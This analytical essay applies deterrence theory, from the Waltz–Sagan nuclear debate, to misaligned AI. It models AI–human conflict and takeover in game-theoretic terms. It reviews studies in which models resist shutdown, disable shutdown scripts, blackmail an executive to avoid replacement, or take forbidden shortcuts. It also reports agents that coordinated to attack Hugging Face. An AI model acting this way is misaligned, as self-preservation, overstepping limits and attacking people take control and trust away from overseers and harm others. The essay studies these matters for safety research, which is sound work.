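In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz and Sagan debated whether more nuclear states would make the world safer. Waltz argued that "more may be better" because new nuclear states would use their weapons to deter threats and keep the peace. Sagan answered that "more will be worse" because new nuclear states lack adequate control over the organisations that handle the weapons.

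According to a summary of one of his articles in Stanford FSI's *Arms Control*, Sagan argues that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies, rather than states or statesmen, control nuclear weapons. If that is right, a filter that selects sane rulers does not select the officers under them, so his argument does not require any ruler to be mad. Sagan's examples come from the United States, which had more money and experience than any new nuclear state. During the Cuban missile crisis the Air Force launched a test missile from California as scheduled, although the Soviet Union might have mistaken it for an attack. At a missile base in Montana, crews gave themselves the ability to launch without the usual safeguards.

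South Asia offers evidence for both men. Waltz pointed out that India and Pakistan had fought three wars before they had nuclear weapons, and he expected the bomb to bring a prolonged peace, with some continued bloodshed in Kashmir. But in 1999, a year after both countries had tested weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line dividing Kashmir near the town of Kargil. The fighting killed roughly a thousand soldiers. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said that his army had not told him about the operation, which its commander, Pervez Musharraf, denied. If Sharif was telling the truth, the army put the country at risk without its ruler's knowledge. But the war stayed small and neither side used a nuclear weapon, as Waltz would have predicted.

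Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz completely unfair, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. But Waltz can be right every time for centuries if the risk per state is small enough. Waltz's evidence also comes mainly from pairs of rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, warns that a world of several regional nuclear rivalries might be harder to manage than the Cold War was.

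Sagan's objection applies to deterrable actors too, because nobody chooses an accident and no threat can prevent one directly. It makes Waltz's claim about rulers less reassuring without refuting it.

### Getting the weapon without building it

The years of work filter out only people who do that work, and others can steal the result. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute, carried home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in small amounts over several months. He hoped to sell it and buy a refrigerator and a stove. Police caught him by chance while arresting his neighbours for stealing batteries. In 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, the South African site that stored the uranium from the country's dismantled bombs, and reached the control room before fleeing without taking any uranium. Smirnov had far too little for a bomb, and nobody knows what the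 men at Pelindaba wanted, but stealing weapons material takes much less patience than making it.

Coups have also brought plotters close to nuclear weapons. In April 1961 French generals seized power in Algiers while France was preparing a nuclear test in the Sahara, and according to some accounts the government hurried the test to keep the device away from them. In August 1991 plotters in Moscow cut off the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, from his nuclear briefcase for three days. One of them, the defence minister, had his own briefcase. But people who stage a coup usually want a country to rule, so Waltz's argument applies to them too, and the greater danger is confusion over who is in command.

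A collapsing state could lose its weapons to people with very different aims. In the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, a critic of Waltz noted that Libya and Syria had both once had nuclear programmes, and asked whether their revolutions could have succeeded if the governments had still had them. It is also unclear who would have ended up with the weapons. Islamic State later overran the part of eastern Syria where Israel had bombed a reactor in 2007.

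A leader can inherit the capability without any violence. Kim Jong Un was in his twenties when his father died in 2011 and left him a nuclear arsenal. Other people had supplied whatever patience and caution North Korea's programme had required. Voters and party committees do assess new leaders, but on many things besides whether they can be deterred.

Finally, a person's intentions can change after he has gained the capability. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He had spent his career working on vaccines. He killed himself before the government could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, he had acquired the skill for good reasons and misused it years later.

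The filter is therefore strongest against people who are undeterrable from the start, such as the leaders of a doomsday cult. It is much weaker against rulers who become desperate after they have built a bomb, but they still need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the armed forces to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House.

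### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were six, or seven if we count India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. Today there are nine. Kennedy's forecast assumed that efforts to stop the spread would fail, so it was not simply wrong. Most governments joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Ogilvie-White, in *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?*, described a debate in the 1990s over whether anyone could predict the spread of nuclear weapons.

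Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, so the argument has hardly been tested. Nine states besides the United States have built them, including South Africa, which dismantled its own, and none has used them in war. If we treat these as nine independent tests, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 28 per cent on the share of new nuclear states that would use the bomb. This record is consistent with Waltz's claim that every new nuclear state behaves like the old ones, but also with one in five using the bomb.

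Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, which gave up their nuclear weapons programs, had prosperous economies or American protection to lose, while North Korea persisted through sanctions and famine. Pressure against nuclear weapons tends to filter out the governments most sensitive to it, so the remaining nuclear states may be harder to deter on average.

Undeterrable governments can make up a larger share of those with the bomb even as the danger falls. Suppose 20 governments want the bomb and two of them are undeterrable. If pressure dissuades nine in ten of the ordinary governments and half of the undeterrable ones, then on average 1.8 ordinary governments and one undeterrable one will get it. The undeterrable share is 10 per cent of those that wanted the bomb and 36 per cent of those that got it. But the chance that someone uses the bomb has fallen, because it depends on the number of undeterrable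 governments, which has halved.

### Does AI replace the staff and the skill?

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which a language model cannot supply. A biological weapon depends more on knowledge and skill, so AI is more likely to weaken the filter there. Suppose AI lets the plotter described above finish in two years instead of ten, with three helpers instead of 20. His chance of getting through without giving up, getting caught or meeting an informer would rise from about 1 per cent to 47 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that AI could remove much of the filter without teaching him anything a specialist doesn't already know. He would also have fewer helpers who might refuse, as Schlesinger was prepared to do.

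The best evidence on skill comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. Half were given the leading language models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other half only the internet. On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of the language-model group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group completed the three core tasks, a difference well within chance.

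The trial is less reassuring than this result suggests. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with a model also tended to get further before they failed. They had about 156 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, while a determined person might take years. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and materials, which a real plotter would have to obtain, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

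Computer-based tests gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them. In a post published by METR (2026), an institute that evaluates AI systems, one of the laboratory trial's researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. So models contained a great deal of knowledge in 2025, but novices could not turn much of it into laboratory results.

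*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the transcripts and notebooks and attributes many of the failures to unworkable plans, whereas a common explanation is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing. In one of the core tasks, 56 participants with language models appeared to have planned correctly and only 12 succeeded, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. But only 29 of the 56 had actually used a plan that could work, often because the models had given wrong advice. Of those 29, 41 per cent succeeded, about twice the rate for all 56. The people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so the rest would probably have succeeded less often even with workable plans. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that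 future trials could find a larger effect. Nobody seems to have published such a trial yet.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that lab inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. This is the judgement of experienced biologists rather than an experimental result, and nine of the 153 novices succeeded, which suggests that even basic skills take time to learn.

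It is also unclear how much the danger would grow if novices improved at lab work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people. They may have expected other obstacles to remain, or thought that much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and people who are already skilled.

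Companies can add their own filter to AI by refusing dangerous requests and banning users who make them, but only while they control the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it to stop refusing. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. None of these figures measures the lag in biology. If that lag is similar, a safeguard on the most capable closed model delays determined people by months, which is long enough to warn others or prepare a defence but short compared with the decades of delay that fissile material has provided.

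Withholding a specialised tool may not work for long either. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). The institute expects agents to get better at this.

So far AI has mattered here by helping people. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. If one did, little of the filter would apply to it, because an agent needs no territory or treasury to become capable and could run copies of itself instead of recruiting helpers who might inform on it.

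## Can a misaligned AI system have something to lose?

The indifferent AI system in the opening example attacks because its L is assumed to be zero. A real misaligned system might have a lot to lose, even without consciousness or feelings. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, treats an AI system as having goals if its actions tend to bring about certain states of affairs rather than others. On that definition, anything that makes those states less likely is a loss for the system.

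### What could a threat take away?

The simplest threat is shutdown. Most goals are easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so shutdown is usually a loss even to a system that doesn't value its own existence. Retraining it to pursue a different goal would be about as bad, because there might then be nothing pursuing the old one. A developer could also cut the system's computing power, confiscate money it had earned or restrict its access to the internet. Smaller penalties like these preserve what Stigler called marginal deterrence, because they leave harsher ones available for worse behavior.

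Copies make these threats harder to carry out. If a system has 1,000 copies in different places, and investigators have an independent 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, their chance of deleting them all is about 0.004 per cent. Whether the threat still deters the system depends on its goal. Losing the other copies would be a temporary setback if one survivor could hide for years and then rebuild. But if the system needs a lot of computing power soon to achieve its goal, losing 99 per cent of its copies would be nearly as bad as losing all of them.

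Threats of deletion would not deter some systems. An AI agent whose only aim is to finish its current task loses nothing from a penalty that comes afterwards, such as deletion, though a threat to interrupt the task could still deter it. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month however it behaves has little to fear from deletion. A system that thinks nobody can find its copies will ignore threats against them, even if it values them highly. In the inequality, L is zero for the agent with one task, Q is low for the system awaiting replacement, and r is close to zero for the system in hiding.

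In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos doubt that deterrence would work on a powerful AI system outside human control. They argue that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable, self-preserving system is unlikely to share those incentives. Economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once the system can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy.

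Their point about incentives is hard to accept for the system they describe. A system that could plan a catastrophe could presumably understand a threat, and one that tries to preserve itself has something to lose. Their point about reach is much stronger. A system that could move between computers around the world would be hard to punish, and most threats would also hurt the owners of those computers. But it would depend on electricity, chips and people to maintain them until it could replace all three, so threats might still deter it for some time after it escaped.

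### Does every system with goals resist shutdown?

Many arguments about AI risk rest on the assumption that a capable system would resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this assumption needs much more support. It is usually defended by appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so almost any agent will try to. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, one of which may be respect for what people want, and resisting shutdown would then serve some of its goals and frustrate another. The argument from instrumental convergence is weakest in the case that matters most, when staying in operation would lead to an existential catastrophe, because the catastrophe would itself frustrate many of the goals a system might have.

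Thorstad also examines two formal results. In one, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the outcome it expects when nobody presses it. Thorstad answers that this describes the agent's preferences before anyone asks it to stop. He argues that the request is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about disasters will take it into account. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk but drops it when told to.

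The other result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to perform optimally in training. They construct unfamiliar situations in which most of these reward functions favour continuing to operate. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because AI models generalise from what they have learned, so a model that would not steal a garden snake, for example, is unlikely to steal an albino one.

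These replies are persuasive about systems that care at least a little about people, but developers would seldom need to threaten such systems. The replies are less reassuring about a system whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare, because it would not count a human catastrophe as a loss and would treat a request to stop as an obstacle.

A system that doesn't mind being shut down is easier to stop, but threatening to shut it down won't deter it. Cullen and colleagues tried to build such systems by training agents to collect coins on a small grid while staying neutral about how long the game lasts. In Thorstad's example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety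 tax, and it has no upper limit. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one offered one, the neutral agent would average about 50.

A neutral agent could still be deterred to some extent. It prefers more coins to fewer in games of the same length, so a threat to take coins away could influence it. If developers make systems indifferent to shutdown, they will need to threaten something other than shutdown to deter them.

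### Why both sides attack in Salib and Goldstein's model

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start from the law today, under which an AI system is its developer's property and the developer may copy, alter or delete it at will. A system whose goals overlap with its developer's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the developer than one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the developer has a strong incentive to replace it. If the system resisted, the police and the courts would side with the developer, so it has to expect opposition from the rest of humanity as well.

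They model this as a game between humans and a moderately powerful AI system that has conflicting goals and can anticipate what others will do. They leave out systems that people can reliably control and systems so strong that they have nothing to fear from people. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Human attacks can include shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI system attacks if it uses any strategy that stops people from pursuing their goals. Either side has reason to aim for permanent victory, since a system that killed only the chief executive who wanted to delete it would face reprisals from a much larger group.

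| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000 each | AI system 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI system leaves humans alone | AI system 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used, but fighting destroys some of them, and it destroys more if both sides attack. Suppose, for illustration, that if humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the system in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

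Salib and Goldstein conclude that the threat of legal penalties would not deter a misaligned AI system, because the system already expects people to delete it and so is in the position of Stigler's thief. On this account, the system resembles the desperate actor more than the apocalyptic one, which is encouraging because others can improve a desperate actor's prospects.

But reassurance alone cannot produce peace in this model. In the table, the system would attack even if it were certain that humans would leave it alone, because it would gain another 2,000. A penalty could in principle outweigh that gain, but a successful attack would leave nobody to impose it. For peace, the system also needs a better reason to keep people around.

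The result depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

Salib and Goldstein think that giving an AI system a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed would probably fail to reassure it. People could respect the right and still make the system work almost entirely for them, for instance by giving nearly all its computers to a successor, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. In their model, if the system obeys, its payoff is 1,500 and the humans' payoff is 3,500.

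The system now does better by obeying than by rebelling, which still brings it 1,000. But this peace depends on people continuing to exploit the system. If they left it alone, it would get 3,000 by living peacefully and 5,000 by attacking, so in this model more generous treatment would make people less safe.

The peace is also fragile. The system needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. The original table provides 5,000, the payoff for attacking a passive opponent. If that payoff were 3,999, no division could satisfy both sides, although the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

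Promises to respect such a right would also be hard to believe. People get less out of the system the better they treat it, so they would always be tempted to revoke the right. A system that expected this would attack before they revoked it.

### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and their interests often conflict with their customers'. Contracts work because a buyer who takes the goods without paying will have to pay anyway, plus legal costs. Courts therefore allow exchanges that neither side would otherwise risk.

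Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary trade between people and AI systems. A contract not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach no court would be left to enforce it. Instead, people might give a system some computing power to use as it liked in exchange for a vaccine design. The system would need property rights to keep what it earned, and protection from deliberate harm so that people couldn't use threats to extort better terms. They cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent and so made foreign merchants reluctant to trade with Portugal.

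In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking, and trade can continue, so each has a reason to preserve the other. If a system has property and a future income, a court could also take these away, so fines and other penalties could deter it from lesser crimes, as they deter people and companies. In the inequality, the right to trade raises both Q and L.

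They support this with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have had less religious conflict recently. In a randomized trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade were more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can change people's attitudes, but none of these groups had a realistic chance of eliminating the other and taking everything. Trade also doesn't always prevent war, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

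The arithmetic also works only if the system is patient. Salib and Goldstein say that a system that valued later trades less would in general just need more of them. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total value can never exceed 3,000, however many trades there are. Trade beats an immediate attack only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade.

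At one trade a day, that is about 20 per cent a year. A system that thought people were more likely than this to abolish its rights would do better to attack at once. With thousands of trades a day, the risk would matter much less, so the conclusion depends on how valuable trade is compared with conquest. Future trade would not matter to an agent that cares only about its current task.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the number of trades must not be fixed in advance. If it is, neither side has any future trade to lose in the last round, so both attack. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they attack then, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. A developer who promises a system five years of rights and then deletion therefore gives it much less reason to be peaceful than the five years would suggest.

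### Could each side trust the other?

Trade makes peace attractive, but attacking can still be rational. If humans are about to attack, the system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. The rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each side prefers peace only if it expects the other to be peaceful.

Suppose that lasting trade is worth 6,000 to the system. If it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that humans will attack immediately, the expected value of trading is 3,600 and that of attacking is 3,400, so it trades. At 60 per cent, the values are 2,400 and 2,600, so it attacks. The system switches from trading to attacking at 50 per cent. If lasting trade were worth 10,000, it would switch at 83 per cent, so the more valuable trade is, the more suspicious of humans the system can be and still keep the peace.

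Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the same danger in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Humans might fear that an AI system was about to gain the upper hand, while the system might expect humans to shut it down. Both might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. The paper cites several works on this problem, including Goldstein's article *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026).

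Uncertainty about strength would make things worse. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states might go to war because each believed it had a good chance of winning. People and an AI system could make the same mistake. Suppose they are competing for resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If both think the system has a 30 per cent chance of winning, it expects 20 from a war and humans expect 60. Any settlement that gives the system between 20 and 40 is then better for both than war. But if the system thinks its chance is 60 per cent while humans still think it is 30, the system will want at least 50 and humans will not offer more than 40. This is one of the political scientist James Fearon's explanations for why states fight wars that leave both worse off.

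A system might try to prove its strength, but a convincing demonstration could frighten people into shutting it down. It could also gain by overstating its strength. Schelling similarly notes that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

### What if people have nothing left to sell?

Salib and Goldstein admit that their solution would fail if people had nothing to offer an AI system. The system would trade for land, computers and other resources only until it had bought what it wanted. After that, it would keep trading only if human labour were worth something to it. They think human labour could remain valuable long after AI systems surpass people at every task, because of comparative advantage.

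Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or do 50 repairs, and a person can write one report or do two repairs. The system is far better at both. But a repair takes the system twice as long as a report, while it takes the person only half as long as a report. If they exchange one report for one repair, both save time.

The example shows that the system does better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that it does better by trading than by getting rid of them. If the land and electricity that support the person could run another copy of the system, which would do 50 repairs an hour, the system would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. Salib and Goldstein's model also keeps the prize for a successful attack at 5,000, although years of profitable trade would leave people with more to steal.

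In a footnote they suggest that people could delay this point with a "dead hand", a mechanism that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AI systems after a takeover. The name comes from a Soviet system that could launch nuclear weapons if the country's leaders were dead. Such a mechanism could punish a successful attack even if nobody was left to respond. But like North Korea's law on automatic retaliation, it could respond to a false alarm, and a capable AI system might disable it first.

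### How large a share would be enough?

Whether a deal can hold also depends on how much the system wants. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world and gets nothing if it fails. Humans offer it a guaranteed 5 per cent of the world's resources if it doesn't try. A system for which twice the resources are always twice as good will refuse, because a 10 per cent chance of everything is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 10 per cent. A system that needs only 1 per cent to satisfy its goals completely will accept, because the deal is certain to satisfy them and an attack has only a 10 per cent chance of doing so.

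The table gives the smallest guaranteed share that would be as good for the system as an attack. The middle column is for a system with diminishing returns, which needs four times as much to be twice as well off. The last column assumes that half of the 1 per cent satisfies half of the system's goals.

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Values resources without limit | Diminishing returns | Satisfied by 1 per cent |
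|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.9% |

A system satisfied by 1 per cent of all resources would not need more however strong it became, so giving it that share would be a small concession for peace. But if fifty unrelated systems each needed their own 1 per cent, they would take half of everything. Satisfying even modest goals therefore requires a larger total share as the number of capable systems grows.

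Nobody knows whether a misaligned system's goals would have such a limit. Developers don't choose a system's goals directly, and training can lead a system to pursue something useful for its own sake. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI agent that learned to collect apples and shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting shields when it no longer faced any monsters. A system that learned to accumulate computing power in this way might never have enough. Even a system with a limited goal can want unlimited resources if it wants to make sure that it has succeeded, because more resources can always protect it against one more risk.

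A modest system that is promised the 1 per cent it needs will accept only if it thinks people are more likely to keep their word than it is to succeed in a takeover. If its chance of success is 10 per cent, it can be quite suspicious of the promise and still accept. If its chance is 90 per cent, it needs to be more than 90 per cent confident in a promise that any later government could break. Software companies routinely retire old versions of their products, which would give the system a reason to doubt the promise.

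A system that is gaining power is particularly hard to bargain with. Suppose that a system which values resources without limit has a 10 per cent chance of winning a conflict now and will have a 50 per cent chance in two years. It might accept a tenth of everything today, but in two years it will want half. People who foresee this have a reason to shut it down while they still can, and a system that foresees their reasoning has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of rising Athenian power.

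They raise this objection to a bare right not to be harmed, and argue that trade avoids it because both sides gain. Trade would avoid it only if the system could expect to gain more from continued exchange than from its improving chance of taking everything. That is very unlikely for a system with unlimited goals, a 90 per cent chance of victory and little need for human labour. Humans could try to keep the system's chance of winning low, but then their safety would depend on denial rather than on trade.

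## How do today's AI systems respond to threats?

Salib and Goldstein's model assumes an AI system that anticipates what people will do to it and acts accordingly. Researchers have investigated whether existing systems do this by telling models that they are about to be shut down, having other parties threaten them, and studying AI agents that broke rules in 2026. Little of this evidence concerns deterrence in the strict sense, because few of the systems had been told that a particular act would lead to a penalty.

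### Models facing shutdown

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, an American research group, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script so they could continue. How often they did this varied greatly with the model and the wording, and the rate reached 97 per cent in some versions of the test. Models resisted more often when told that they would never run again.

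Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous because they asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) accept in *Instrumental Choices* that ambiguity and sensitivity to wording explain much of the behaviour. A model that disables a script because it thinks its user wants the maths finished is not trying to survive. But ambiguity probably does not explain everything, because Schlatter's paper, which came out two months after Rajamanoharan and Nanda's reply, reports that some models interfered even when instructed not to.

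Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In its best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Instructions forbidding such behaviour cut this to 37 per cent. In another version, which asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, Claude blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. These rates do not show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

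Both experiments test desperation more than deterrence. The model was going to be replaced whatever it did, so Q in the inequality was low, and nobody had attached a penalty to sabotage or blackmail. To test deterrence, the experimenters would have had to promise to keep the model running if it behaved well and threaten to delete it if it did not.

### Why models broke rules in 2026

*Instrumental Choices* tested ten newer models in more realistic conditions. Each model worked as an agent on seven office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was nearly spent. Every task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

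The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions of the task had very different effects.

| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in the rate of shortcuts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | ordinary version | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | ordinary version | +6.2 |
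| Rule against the shortcut made vague | ordinary version | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | ordinary version | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added | critical version | −0.5 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | permitted and useful | −7.6 |

Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the ordinary version and in 37 when the official route was blocked. Blocking the route lowers Q, because an agent that follows the rules now fails. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed from the transcripts that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts aimed at completing the task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route before it broke the rule.

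Higher stakes made no difference, as the inequality predicts. If the official route is open, an agent can get everything it wants without breaking a rule, so raising the value of success makes both following and breaking the rules more attractive. The experiment never combined critical stakes with a blocked route, so stakes may still matter to an agent with no honest way to succeed.

Models responded differently to the blocked route. When one task left them 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

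In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task could not be done. Neither change involved a threat. The results suggest that whether a model breaks a rule depends heavily on its situation, which is evidence against treating the model as a fixed type. But all the tasks were short and had no lasting consequences, and none of the versions varied the punishment for breaking the rule.

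### When someone else makes the threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) studies threats against the person an agent works for. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by telling it to care just as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. Alice can then threaten to burn the money, which is equally effective and costs her the same, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed. This works only if Alice believes that the agent has the surrogate goal.

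The researchers wrote 101 scenarios and compared four ways of giving a model a surrogate goal. Training the model on examples and using three separate requests both worked much better than a simple instruction. In the three-request method, the first request asks the model whether a scenario contains a threat to burn money, the second translates that threat into the ordinary threat, and the third asks for a decision without mentioning surrogate goals. This method disturbed the model's other behaviour least. The experiments used older models, from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation.

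The preliminary tests are more relevant to deterrence than the main result. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in at the same rate to real threats and to pointless ones, such as Alice threatening to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues could not test their methods on a model that treated all threats alike, so they wrote longer instructions to make the models behave more sensibly.

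A model that gives in to a threat of pineapple pizzas is not comparing the loss with the benefit. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from human writing that people who make odd threats usually have a reason to expect them to work. If so, it is responding to the form of the threat. Developers can also change how an agent responds to threats through instructions or training, so they could deliberately make one undeterrable. A company might want an agent that never gives in to extortion, and a government might want one that never backs down in a crisis.

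In 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. No model chose to give way, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when given a deadline. This fits Salib and Goldstein's point that cooperation breaks down once both sides know which round is the last.

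These games provide little evidence about how a model would respond to threats against itself, because a model playing a president loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed. They are better evidence about the advice a model might give a real president, and that evidence is worrying because deterrence between nuclear states has relied on leaders who sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did in 1962.

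### What did the agents that attacked Hugging Face have to lose?

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers and some private data before the company locked them out on 13 July.

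OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. This reasoning is useful but imperfect evidence, since a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its behaviour. There was also so much of it that the investigators had to use AI models, which were often unreliable, to read most of it.

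Many of the agents on the board had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, report that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the discussion on the board was about those tasks. These agents had no honest way to succeed, as in the worst condition of *Instrumental Choices*.

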